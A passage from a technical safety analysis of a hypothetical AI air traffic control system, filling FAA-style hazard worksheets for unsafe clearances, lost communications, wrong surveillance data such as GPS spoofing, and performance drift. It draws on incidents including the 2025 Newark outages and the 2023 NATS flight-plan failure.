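The worksheet must list the rate of each harmful effect. If one wrong clearance in 1,000 leads to a near miss, as assumed in the earlier scoring example, the rate before any safety requirements are in place is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ near misses per hour. The monitor and the supervising controller reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if 1% of errors have a shared cause.

| Column | Entry for H1 |
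|---|---|
| 1 and 2, hazard | H1: the AI issues an unsafe clearance, mistimes or withholds one, or a pilot mishears one |
| 3, causes | Situations that were rare in training, invented or misspoken values, similar call signs, speech recognition errors |
| 4, system states | ACT, heavy traffic and cloud, with (a) two airliners well above the ground or (b) two light aircraft without TCAS |
| 5 and 6, controls, with justification | (a) TCAS, which works without the AI or the controller; (b) none proven against a clearance into conflict, because controllers have no record of acting on conflict alerts while supervising an AI |
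| 7, effects | Two aircraft pass 100 to 500 feet apart; a fatal mid-air collision |
| 8 and 9, severity, with rationale | Near miss: Major, because of the distance. Collision: Catastrophic, because people die |
| 10 and 11, likelihood, with rationale | Near miss: Probable, at 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour (assumed). Collision: needs a model based on recorded traffic |
| 12, initial risk | Near miss: 3B. Collision: high in (b), because the AI's error alone could cause it |
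| 13, safety requirements | An independent monitor, fixed phrases, readback comparison, clearances that expire, rules for TCAS manoeuvres, controller supervision, no ACT in (b), a log of blocked and missed errors. ATO plans to implement: yes (assumed) |
| 14, organisation responsible | The office that buys the system |
| 15, predicted residual risk | Near miss: 3D, at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (assumed). Collision: depends on the traffic model in (a); avoided in ACT in (b) |
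| 16, safety performance targets | The monitor blocks no more than one clearance in 10,000 and misses no more than two wrong ones a year |

The worksheet forbids ACT for light aircraft without TCAS because a single fault could make both the AI and the monitor fail. Under the FAA's common cause rule, that makes a fatal collision a high risk. AOV, the independent oversight office, would also have to approve the remedies.

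The second performance target is needed because the monitor cannot count the errors it misses, so reviewers would have to find them in recorded flights. The FAA says that if no data source exists for a target, the panel should make collecting the data a safety requirement, which is why the log appears in column 13. At the assumed rates, about 1.7 wrong clearances a year would get past the monitor at one position, including any that the controller then stopped. If the failures were independent, only about one would get past it every six years. Finding two in the first year would be a strong sign that the AI and the monitor share a weakness.

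## What if the AI, the controllers and the pilots lose contact?

The protections against H1 help only if someone transmits the clearance and a pilot hears it. H2 covers failures of the radio, the ground lines and the AI itself. During these failures, aircraft continue on the last clearance they received.

In their STPA study of air taxis, Elizebeth and colleagues distinguished unsafe decisions from correct decisions that nobody carries out. In most H2 failures, a correct decision never reaches the aircraft, so engineers won't find the fault in the trained model.

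### What a failed link looks like

The reference system depends on five links. A fault in any of them can leave the AI's log showing that all is well.

| Link | What the pilot notices | What the AI's log may show |
|---|---|---|
| Radio between ground and aircraft | Nobody answers, or the AI keeps talking but never replies | Clearance sent, readback awaited |
| Text datalink | No message, or one that arrives too late to be useful | Message sent, reply awaited |
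| Lines between facilities | Nothing at first, then a controller who is not expecting the flight | Flight handed to the next sector |
| Connection between the AI and its computing site | The AI falls silent, though the human controller can still speak | Clearance composed and sent |
| The AI's voice output | Silence, or a hiss that blocks the frequency | Clearance spoken |

Silence is normal on an aviation radio, so a pilot who hears nothing for half a minute will usually assume that nobody has anything to say. In a sector with a clearance every 20 seconds, crews might suspect a problem within a minute, but late at night it could take much longer.

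The AI can also fail to notice that contact is lost. Suppose it tells a flight to turn, but the transmitter has failed. If the software marks the clearance as delivered when the audio leaves the computer, the AI may plan the next few clearances around a turn that never happens. It should keep other aircraft clear of the flight's old path until the pilot reads the clearance back and radar shows the turn.

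A voice system that freezes with its transmitter on could be worse than one that goes silent. Only one station can usefully speak on a frequency at a time, so the stuck transmitter would block the human controller and the pilots. A simple timer, separate from the AI, should cut off any transmission that lasts more than 15 seconds (an assumed limit).

Datalink avoids mishearing, but it is too slow for urgent turns. In the United States, controllers use it mainly for departure clearances and routine messages at cruising altitude. The reference system could use it for less urgent messages, such as the next sector's radio frequency.

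### How traffic and weather change the severity

The FAA's manual rates lost communications by what has failed and by the system state.

| Failure | System state | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| One air-to-ground frequency | Clear weather, or cloud with low to normal traffic | Minimal or Minor |
| One air-to-ground frequency | Cloud and heavy traffic | Major |
| Several frequencies at once | Low to normal traffic, in any weather | Major |
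| Several frequencies at once | Heavy traffic, in any weather | Hazardous |
| Lines between ground facilities | Any traffic | Minor |

If one frequency fails and the crews switch to another, the effect is Minimal. The same failure can become Major as the weather worsens and the evening arrivals begin. When several frequencies fail in heavy traffic, the effect is Hazardous even in good weather, probably because crews who can see some of the traffic still cannot organise all of it.

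The Minor rating for ground lines assumes controllers notice the failure and switch to another means of communication. That rating would be too low for a line that also carries a sector's radio audio. The manual says the severity of a telecommunications failure depends on the services the line supports, so the panel needs to know what each line carries.

### Newark in 2025

In July 2024, the FAA moved control of the airspace around Newark airport from a facility on Long Island to one in Philadelphia. The radar data still came through Long Island, over telecommunications lines. On the afternoon of 28 April 2025, the main line failed and the backup did not take over. Controllers in Philadelphia could not see aircraft on radar or talk to them. Officials said controllers lost radio contact for about 30 seconds, but by other accounts the outage lasted up to 90 seconds. In 90 seconds, an aircraft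 at 180 knots covers 4.5 nautical miles, which is one and a half times the required separation.

No aircraft collided, but several controllers took trauma leave. Delays and cancellations continued for weeks, and United cut 35 round trips a day from its Newark schedule. A similar failure on 9 May lasted about 90 seconds, but it came shortly before 4 a.m., when there was little traffic. Another fault two days later led to a stop of about 45 minutes, although the backup line worked.

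Officials blamed old telecommunications equipment, including copper wiring. The FAA added three data connections between the two facilities, began replacing copper with fibre, and installed a temporary backup system in Philadelphia. Nobody showed that AI had caused any of these failures.

### The nationwide fault of November 2026

The failure on 13 November 2026, mentioned earlier in connection with SMART, affected far more of the country. According to the FAA's account in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts hit the telecommunications network every four to five seconds, disrupting radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 en route centres and some approach facilities. The FAA stopped departures from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Some frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could keep directing traffic, and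 all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the fault. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the trouble had started weeks earlier, by 21 October, when a technician tried to install new equipment at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician worked for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network. The FAA also found excess network traffic coming from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

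The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse when a circuit moved from copper to fibre. *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, reported that explanation. HPE owns the maker of the routers where the FAA says the flood began. It told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that its device worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail." Both accounts could be true, because two devices can each work as configured and still flood a network together, which a table of failed parts could easily miss.

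No public account shows that AI caused the fault. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) that the government saw "zero" indication that November's various technology outages were linked or malicious. They added that AI is finding software flaws and that companies' rushed patches for them can cause glitches, but nobody has tied the FAA's fault to such a patch.

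Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy criticised L3Harris for taking too long to locate and contain the problem, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The company has promised better monitoring. Hanson also notes that a misconfigured router caused an FAA outage in 2009 that delayed 820 flights, so a panel would have trouble arguing that network faults are too rare to matter. The reference system cannot wait for technicians to find a cause, because its aircraft may need instructions within a minute.

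### Detecting a dead link

A heartbeat is a short message sent at regular intervals to show that a link still works. Suppose the AI's computing site and the controller's position exchange one every second, and one in 1,000 is lost at random. An alarm that goes off after two missed heartbeats in a row would give about 32 false alarms a year, while one that waits for three would give about one every 32 years. Waiting for the third miss delays the alarm by only one second. False alarms would be more common in practice because real losses tend to come in bursts. Each heartbeat also needs a time stamp, because an overloaded network may deliver messages late instead of losing them.

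Heartbeat signals on the ground do not show whether a pilot can hear the radio, and the AI cannot broadcast a test tone every second on a busy frequency. A separate receiver nearby could monitor the frequency for each clearance and trigger an alarm if it picked up nothing within two seconds. It would not detect a failure in an aircraft's own radio, so the AI would still have to wait for a readback. If a clearance takes four seconds to say, and the AI waits five seconds, repeats it and waits another five, it needs 18 seconds to conclude that the pilot cannot hear. At 180 knots, the aircraft flies 0.9 nautical miles in that time.

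In ACT, the AI could also mistake a broken link for the controller's consent. If the controller's stop command never arrives, the AI will transmit a wrong clearance no matter how quickly the controller reacted. The AI should therefore transmit only while it receives heartbeats from the controller's position. In ADVISE, the display should remove old proposals when the heartbeats stop, because a frozen proposal looks the same as a current one.

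### Clearances that stay safe in silence

The time limit for detecting a failure depends on how long aircraft stay safe without another instruction. Assume that the AI must always leave each aircraft at least 60 seconds of safe flight on its current clearance. The designers could divide that minute as follows, with all figures assumed:

10 s to detect the failure + 25 s for the controller to understand it and switch radios + 15 s to speak + 10 s for crews to respond = 60 s

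Trials with controllers would have to show whether 25 seconds is realistic. A controller can give about three short instructions in 15 seconds of speaking. If each of the 36 hourly arrivals spends 12 minutes in the sector, about seven aircraft are there at once, so the controller could not reach them all in time. The AI would have to ensure that no more than three aircraft needed an instruction that urgently, and the display should list those aircraft first.

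The risk of losing contact limits how the AI can direct traffic. Suppose a flight at 180 knots is 4 nautical miles from its final approach path, and aircraft on the other side of that path are landing on a parallel runway. Unless the flight turns, it will cross the path in 80 seconds. The AI could give the turn and the approach clearance together, well in advance, so the crew can join the path without another message. It could also keep the flight 1,000 feet above the parallel traffic until it has turned. Either method makes it harder to adjust the spacing late, so the sector might handle fewer than 36 arrivals an hour.

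### What pilots do when the radio fails

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.185, tells pilots what to do if they lose two-way radio contact. In weather clear enough to fly by sight, they continue that way and land as soon as practicable. In cloud, the rule covers three things:

- **Route:** Pilots follow the last assigned route. If a controller was guiding them by headings, they fly directly to the point or route that the controller said the headings were leading to. Without an assigned route, they use the one they were told to expect or, failing that, the one in their flight plan.
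- **Altitude:** On each part of the route, they fly at the highest of the last assigned altitude, the minimum permitted altitude and the altitude they were told to expect.
- **Approach:** If their clearance ends at a point where an approach begins, they start down as close as possible to the time the controller gave them for further clearance. If they have no such time, they use their estimated time of arrival.

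The AI has to allow for these rules before anything fails. If it has cleared a flight to 4,000 feet and the minimum altitude on the next part of the route is 5,000, a crew that loses contact will climb to 5,000, possibly towards another aircraft. The AI should also say what each heading is for, for example that heading 180 leads to the final approach path, so that a crew that loses contact knows where the heading was meant to take them.

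Crews can also set their transponder to 7600, the code for radio failure, and try the previous sector or the emergency frequency. The AI should recognise the code but cannot rely on it, because crews will not set it until they notice they have lost contact.

The rule works best when one aircraft's radio fails, because controllers can move other aircraft out of its way. If the sector's transmitter fails, several crews may follow the rule at once with nobody keeping them apart. The panel could count the rule as a control for the failure of one aircraft's radio, but would have difficulty justifying that for a transmitter failure.

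### Backup routes and transfer of the sector

The AI and the controller need separate routes to the radio sites. Buying the routes from two suppliers does not guarantee separation, because both cables may run through the same building. Mixing equipment can also create faults, and L3Harris says this happened in November. The two routes should share no equipment, and neither should be able to flood the other with messages.

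The controller also needs a backup radio with its own transmitter, receiver, power supply and line. A second transmitter may not be enough if one fault can disable both. In May 2025, both transmitters covering part of Denver Center's airspace failed for about 90 seconds, and controllers had to reach pilots on another frequency. Controllers should use the backup for ordinary calls every day, because the Newark backup failed when controllers there needed it.

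Neighbouring sectors must also stop sending aircraft, because at 36 arrivals an hour a ten-minute outage would otherwise bring in six more. The facilities should agree beforehand that neighbours will hold arrivals when the sector's heartbeats stop, without waiting for a telephone call that may depend on the same failed line. If a neighbouring facility has radar coverage and a working frequency, it can take over the aircraft already in the sector. To prepare for this, the AI should send that facility an updated list of current clearances every few seconds.

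### The completed worksheet for H2

We assume that the sector loses one frequency once a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times per operational hour, and that one such loss in 100 leads to a Major near miss in cloud and heavy traffic. The near-miss rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. We also assume that several frequencies fail together once in 20 years, and that one such failure in 20 leads to a Hazardous near miss in heavy traffic, which gives a rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Both rates fall in the Remote category.

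The safety requirements should help less when several frequencies fail, because the cause is more likely to affect the backup too. In the worksheet, the requirements prevent an assumed 95% of the Major near misses but only 80% of the Hazardous ones.

| Column | Entry for H2 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, hazard | H2: the AI, the controller and the pilots cannot reach one another, or the AI stops working |
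| 3, causes | Failed transmitter or receiver, cut or flooded line, lost computing site, frozen voice output, backup that does not take over |
| 4, system states | Heavy traffic, with (a) one frequency lost in cloud or (b) several lost in any weather |
| 5 and 6, controls, with justification | TCAS on airliners, which needs no ground radio; lost-communication rules, if only one aircraft's radio fails |
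| 7, effects | (a) Two aircraft pass 100 to 500 feet apart; (b) two aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart; in either state, a fatal mid-air collision |
| 8 and 9, severity, with rationale | (a) Major and (b) Hazardous, from the FAA's examples; collision: Catastrophic |
| 10 and 11, likelihood, with rationale | (a) Remote, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour; (b) Remote, at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (both assumed); collision: needs a traffic model |
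| 12, initial risk | (a) 3C; (b) 2C; collision: high if one fault can silence both the AI and the controller and the aircraft lack TCAS |
| 13, safety requirements | Separate routes, independent backup radio, heartbeats, nearby receiver, transmission timer, 60 seconds of safe flight, automatic stop on new arrivals. ATO plans to implement: yes (assumed) |
| 14, organisation responsible | The office that buys the system, with the FAA's technicians for lines and radios |
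| 15, predicted residual risk | (a) 3D and (b) 2D, both at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (assumed); collision: depends on the traffic model and on proof that the backup is independent |
| 16, safety performance targets | The system detects every dead ground link within 10 seconds of the first failed message or missed heartbeat, and the backup radio works in every daily check |

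## What if the data the AI relies on are wrong?

In H3, the AI works properly but its data are wrong, so it may choose a clearance that would have been safe if the data were right. The same data can also mislead the monitor and the controller.

### From sensor to model

The reference system gets aircraft positions mainly from ground radar and Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). With ADS-B, each aircraft calculates its own position using navigation satellites, such as GPS, and broadcasts it about twice a second. The AI also needs several other inputs, each of which can fail in different ways.

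| Input | Path to the AI | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Radar position | The antenna measures distance and direction, and software joins the measurements into a track | Biased: an antenna misaligned by one degree shifts an aircraft 30 nautical miles away by half a mile |
| ADS-B position | The aircraft's satellite receiver calculates a position, and ground stations pick up the broadcast | Falsified: counterfeit satellite signals give the receiver a wrong position |
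| Altitude | A pressure sensor on the aircraft feeds the transponder, which sends the figure to radar and in ADS-B messages | Biased: the sensor gives 5,000 feet when the aircraft is at 4,000 |
| Identity | The crew sets a transponder code, and software matches it to a flight plan | Swapped: two crews set each other's codes |
| Flight plan | The airline files it, FAA computers distribute it and controllers amend it | Stale: controllers agree a change by telephone and nobody enters it |
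| Weather | Weather radar and airport sensors feed a shared map | Stale: a storm moving at 30 knots is 5 nautical miles from its place on a ten-minute-old map |
| Airspace status | Staff enter closed areas and the runway in use | Missing: nobody enters a new closure |

Most of these faults can affect any input. For example, a radar track can also go stale. Altitude is the most difficult input because radar and ADS-B pass on the same measurement, although they appear to be two sources.

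### Why a believable error is worse than a gap

In the FAA's severity examples, a wrong aircraft position is Major, while the loss of a position can be Minimal if controllers have another source. Controllers can switch to that source when data are missing, but it helps with wrong data only if someone compares the two sources.

A simple timer can detect a gap in the data, but a wrong position that looks plausible sets off no alarm. But losing every source is also rated Major, so discarding all data that look doubtful would not make the AI safe.

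### Satellite jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so other transmissions can easily interfere with them. Jamming blocks them, which crews usually notice at once. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a false position, sometimes without a cockpit warning. The aircraft may then broadcast the false position by ADS-B.

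Aircraft lost the GPS signal 30.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2022, 56.1 times in 2024 and 57.1 times in 2025, according to the airline association IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems.) The 2025 figure is provisional. The figures come from equipment on the aircraft, so they are more reliable than voluntary reports, but they don't include spoofing. Spoofing is the more dangerous fault for the AI, and IATA is still developing a measure of it.

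Spoofing happens during approach. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, Simon Innocent of Honeywell, which sells navigation equipment, said the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. He also repeated an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher.

Measures of growth differ widely. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, cites an IATA finding that incidents rose 193% between 2023 and 2025 across regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East. IATA's rate of lost signals per flight rose 43% over the same period. A panel would need a rate per flight for its own airspace.

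That rate should be lower in most of the United States, because the worst interference occurs near conflict zones. EASA's list for the week to 25 November 2026 puts the airspace around Ankara first. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* reports that interference around the Baltic disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in four months, and more than 27% of flights in the last month. But IATA also lists faulty television transmitters and personal jammers as possible sources, and those can be anywhere. An aircraft can also arrive with a receiver still affected by earlier interference. IATA found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover, and some faults last for the rest of the flight.

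*Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ADS-B broadcasts to map where spoofing occurs. Passing aircraft appear to fly in circles near Smolensk in Russia, and some aircraft over the Black Sea appear to be on approach to airports in Crimea. The false approaches would be harder for an arrivals AI to reject than the circles, because they look like ordinary arriving traffic.

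EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future and describes its side effects for controllers, including uncoordinated climbs and more pilots asking for headings. An AI controller would therefore have more clearances to issue when its data were least reliable.

### What position errors do to a learned model

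The clearest measurements come from simulations of small delivery drones. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a model trained on accurate data to keep drones 100 metres apart by changing their speed. They then added errors of up to 60 metres in position and 2 metres per second in speed, chosen to hide the danger as well as possible. The number of times drones came within 100 metres of each other rose from 0.02 to 0.67 per run of about 65 drones.

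Zongo and Wei compared two remedies for wrong data. Both began by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation that the errors could be hiding. In the first, software checked the model's chosen speed against that situation and overrode it if necessary. This barely helped. The researchers think the check disrupted manoeuvres that the model had learned to carry out over many steps, because it looked only one second ahead. In the second, the model received the dangerous situation as its input, which cut close encounters by about 90%. When the data were accurate, however, the second remedy raised close encounters from 0.02 to 0.08 per run.

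The reference system's monitor looks minutes ahead, so this result does not show that it would fail. The result suggests giving the planner cautious positions when data quality drops, as well as checking its output. The rates do not apply to airliners, because an error of 60 metres is 60% of the drones' separation but about 1% of the reference sector's 3 nautical miles. A proportional error in that sector would be 1.8 nautical miles.

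Training an AI on corrupted data can also help it tolerate errors. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) corrupted a random share of the data that drones received. A model trained on accurate data had almost no close encounters until about 25% of the data were wrong, but had about 18 per run at 95%. A model trained on corrupted data had almost none until about 35%, and about five per run at 95%. Each error in these tests was independent of the one before, whereas real spoofing can shift a reported position slowly and smoothly. The researchers expect the model trained on corrupted data to lose some of its advantage in that case.

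### The flight plan that stopped two computers

Correct data can also cause trouble if software misreads them. On 28 August 2023, one valid flight plan stopped automatic flight plan processing at NATS in Britain. An independent panel reconstructed what happened in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned:

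1. An airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included a waypoint with the code DVL, at Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
2. Eurocontrol converted the plan to a European format and added more waypoints. One was Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.
3. The NATS software found where the flight would enter British airspace, then looked for the exit. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
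4. It tried Deauville next, found DVL in the original plan and accepted it. But that DVL was in North Dakota, so the flight seemed to leave British airspace before entering it.
5. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from controllers. The backup received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected too.

This took about 20 seconds. Staff could then process only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, a queue sent it the same plan again. They called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and it found the solution in about 30 minutes. The failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million, but NATS recorded no safety incidents as a direct result.

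The panel argued that the system should have quarantined the plan and carried on. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping was the safest choice. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the plan from reaching the backup. NATS's argument is reasonable for plans that controllers will need hours later, but weaker for the reference system, where a sudden stop would leave about seven aircraft with a controller who had not been directing them. The AI should therefore first set aside the affected flight's data, and stop altogether only if the problem spreads.

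The software had already processed more than 15 million flight plans. One failure in 15 million is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per plan, which the FAA would call Extremely Remote. At 800 plans an hour, that rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is Probable. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoints, but the programmers left out that logic and testing did not reveal the omission.

The panel told NATS to review its contingency plans, the availability of engineers and its software testing. It also asked NATS to explain which of its systems use different software in the main and backup computers. NATS already used different software for radar and aircraft radio, but said cost was the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere. All 34 of the panel's recommendations are now complete or part of continuing policy and practice, according to the CAA's *Addendum* (2026).

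### A check for each kind of fault

No single check covers every way in which data can be wrong.

| Fault | Check | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A timer raises an alarm, and the AI switches to another source | A closure that nobody entered |
| Stale | Data carry the time of measurement and expire | Old data with a new time stamp |
| Swapped | Software compares the code, call sign and path with the flight plan | Two similar flights on similar paths |
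| Biased | Software compares independent sensors | An error smaller than the tolerance |
| Falsified | Software looks for impossible movement and poor integrity flags, and compares a position from another source | A slow drift that stays within the tolerance |

Checks for impossible movement are easy to write. For example, a jump of 2 nautical miles in one second would mean a speed of 7,200 knots. Lo and colleagues also suggest looking for airliners that seem to fly too slowly, but this works better at cruising altitude than in an approach sector, where 180 knots is normal. A sudden change in the difference between an aircraft's pressure altitude and its satellite height is another sign of spoofing, which can alter the satellite height but should not alter the pressure altitude.

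Each ADS-B message includes integrity flags, which indicate how far to trust the reported position. These values often worsen during jamming, but a receiver that accepts counterfeit signals may still send good ones. Multilateration is a better check because it locates the aircraft by comparing when one transmission arrives at several ground stations, without using the position in the message.

Time stamps need protection too, because EASA lists time shifts among the symptoms of spoofing. Ground stations should add their own time stamps to the data they receive, using clocks that can run without satellites.

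Someone could also tamper with the messages themselves. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) explains that deleted messages leave obvious gaps, while gradual changes to a position or altitude are subtle. Authentication, which proves who sent a message, would help expose invented or altered ones. It would not help when a genuine aircraft broadcasts a position that its own receiver got wrong. Adding authentication to ADS-B would require changing equipment on aircraft worldwide, so the reference system should first authenticate the ground links that carry flight plans, weather and airspace status.

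### One offset caught and one missed

Suppose the radar updates every five seconds, and software compares each radar position with the ADS-B position for the same moment. The two positions normally differ by up to 0.3 nautical miles, so an alarm sounds when the gap exceeds 0.5 nautical miles on three updates in a row. These figures are assumed.

An eastbound flight's ADS-B position starts to drift ahead of the aircraft by 0.01 nautical miles a second. This adds only 36 knots to its apparent speed, so the data pass the check for impossible movement. If the two sources agreed at the start, the gap reaches 0.5 nautical miles after 50 seconds, and the alarm sounds after 65 seconds. The AI then stops using ADS-B for that flight.

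Suppose ADS-B shows two other aircraft 3.2 nautical miles apart, but each is really 0.4 nautical miles closer to the other. They are 2.4 nautical miles apart and have lost separation. Neither error exceeds 0.5 nautical miles, so the comparison raises no alarm. Lowering the limit to 0.3 would catch both errors, but it would also cause many false alarms from normal differences.

The designers could instead require 4 nautical miles between aircraft, enough to cover an undetected error of 0.5 nautical miles in each position. But at 140 knots on final approach, this would allow only 35 landings an hour, and the sector takes 36 arrivals an hour. A monitor that used only radar would be better because it would measure the gap as about 2.4 nautical miles and warn the controller. It would need the original radar positions, because air traffic software often combines radar and ADS-B into a single track,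 which a false ADS-B position could distort.

Comparing radar with ADS-B does not reveal a false altitude, because both use the altitude the aircraft reports. When a pilot first calls, US controllers compare the altitude the pilot gives with the one on the display, and they do not rely on the display if the two differ by 300 feet or more. The AI should do the same. Because a sensor can still fail later, it should also compare pressure altitude with satellite-derived height throughout the flight.

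### When the sources disagree

If sources disagree about one flight, the AI should stop giving it new clearances and alert the controller, who can ask the crew for their position. The AI should keep other traffic away from everywhere the flight might be. If the AI has followed the rule proposed for H2, the flight's last clearance should keep it safe for another 60 seconds.

If three or more flights (an assumed threshold) show the same disagreement, the source itself is probably at fault. The AI should then stop using ADS-B, work from radar with wider spacing, and ask neighbouring sectors to hold new arrivals. If the radar is doubtful too, the controller has to take over, with help from any neighbouring facility that has a reliable picture.

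### The completed worksheet for H3

If a wrong position reaches the AI once in 1,000 operational hours, and one in 1,000 of these errors leads to a Major near miss, wrong positions cause 10⁻⁶ such near misses per hour. If false altitudes are ten times rarer but ten times more likely to lead to a near miss, because they defeat more of the protections, they cause near misses at the same rate. We assume that the safety requirements prevent 95% of the near misses from wrong positions but only 50% of those from false altitudes.

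Under the common cause rule, a fatal collision caused by a false altitude is a high risk. That danger already exists with human controllers, so the panel would also have to judge how much the AI adds to it.

| Column | Entry for H3 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, hazard | H3: the AI works correctly on false, missing or out-of-date data |
| 3, causes | Jamming or spoofing, misaligned radar, faulty altitude sensor, swapped codes, plans or closures that nobody updated |
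| 4, system states | ACT, heavy traffic and cloud, with (a) one aircraft's ADS-B position wrong and radar working or (b) one aircraft's altitude wrong |
| 5 and 6, controls, with justification | (a) TCAS on airliners, which measures distance with its own radio signals, although IATA lists its loss as a possible effect of interference; (b) none proven, because TCAS and both ground alerts use the same altitude |
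| 7, effects | Two aircraft pass 100 to 500 feet apart; a fatal mid-air collision |
| 8 and 9, severity, with rationale | Near miss: Major, from the FAA's example of a wrong position. Collision: Catastrophic, because people die |
| 10 and 11, likelihood, with rationale | Near miss: Remote in both states, at 10⁻⁶ per hour (assumed). Collision: needs a traffic model |
| 12, initial risk | Near miss: 3C in both states. Collision: high in (b), because one false altitude can defeat every protection |
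| 13, safety requirements | Radar and ADS-B comparison, radar-only positions for the monitor, movement and altitude checks, ground time stamps, authenticated ground links, quarantine of one flight's data, no ACT for a flight whose sources disagree. ATO plans to implement: yes (assumed) |
| 14, organisation responsible | The office that buys the system, with the offices that run the radar and ADS-B networks |
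| 15, predicted residual risk | Near miss: (a) 3D, at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour; (b) 3C, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (both assumed). Collision: depends on the traffic model and, in (b), on proof that the satellite height is an independent check |
| 16, safety performance targets | The comparison flags every position gap that stays above 0.5 nautical miles within 15 seconds, and reviewers find no more than one undetected wrong position a year |

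## What if the AI's performance gets worse in service?

In H4, the data are correct and the equipment works, but the AI makes more mistakes than it did when the panel scored H1. Suppose engineers measured one wrong clearance in 10,000 before the system entered service, and a year later the rate is two in 10,000.

Fault alarms won't reveal the drop in performance. They sound when something stops, goes missing or leaves a permitted range. In H4, the heartbeats continue, the inputs pass the checks described for H3, and the clearances are correctly worded.

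### Four ways to get worse

Traffic and procedures can change after the AI is trained. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) distinguishes data drift, in which some situations become more common, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same situation changes. A month of unusual winds that causes more eastward landings is data drift. Concept drift would occur if arrivals used to descend to 4,000 feet, but a new procedure stops them at 5,000 because departures now climb to 4,000 beneath them. An AI trained on recordings from before the change may keep clearing arrivals to 4,000 feet.

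Some conditions are so rare that the training data barely include them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car built for Europe. The car doesn't need to recognize Chinese road signs, but it does need to recognize rare European ones, and it may miss those if few training images showed them. Eastward landings are such a condition for the reference system.

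Heavy computing load can delay the AI's answers. Assume that the planner needs two seconds to prepare a clearance when seven aircraft are in the sector, and that requests come every 20 seconds on average. If requests arrive at random and computing times vary, a standard queueing formula gives the average response time:

response time = computing time ÷ (1 − share of time the computer is busy)

The computer is busy 10% of the time, so an answer takes 2.2 seconds. If a storm fills the sector with 13 aircraft, requests come every 10 seconds. A planner that compares aircraft in pairs then has 78 pairs to check instead of 21, and each clearance needs 7.4 seconds of computing. The computer is now busy 74% of the time, which would not trigger an alarm set for 90% load, but the average answer takes 29 seconds, in which an aircraft at 180 knots flies 1.4 nautical miles.

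An update can also improve average performance while making some cases worse. Suppose 95,000 of every 100,000 clearances are for westward landings and 5,000 are for eastward ones.

| Model | Wrong, landing west | Wrong, landing east | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| New | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The new model makes fewer errors overall, but when aircraft land towards the east, a wrong clearance now comes every 4.6 hours instead of every 9.3. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with an Airbus speech recognition model. After engineers trained it on Chinese-accented speech, the model made more errors on accents it had already learned.

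### What happens when a model leaves home

Few researchers have followed one model through years of service, but several have moved a model to a new location, which changes its data more quickly.

Wee and colleagues further trained a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on air traffic recordings with Southeast Asian accents, then tested it on those accents and on two other collections of recordings. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words for every 100 words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

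| Test recordings | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian accents | 123% | 10% |
| German, Swiss and French accents | 91% | 51% |
| A collection with lighter accents | 96% | 57% |

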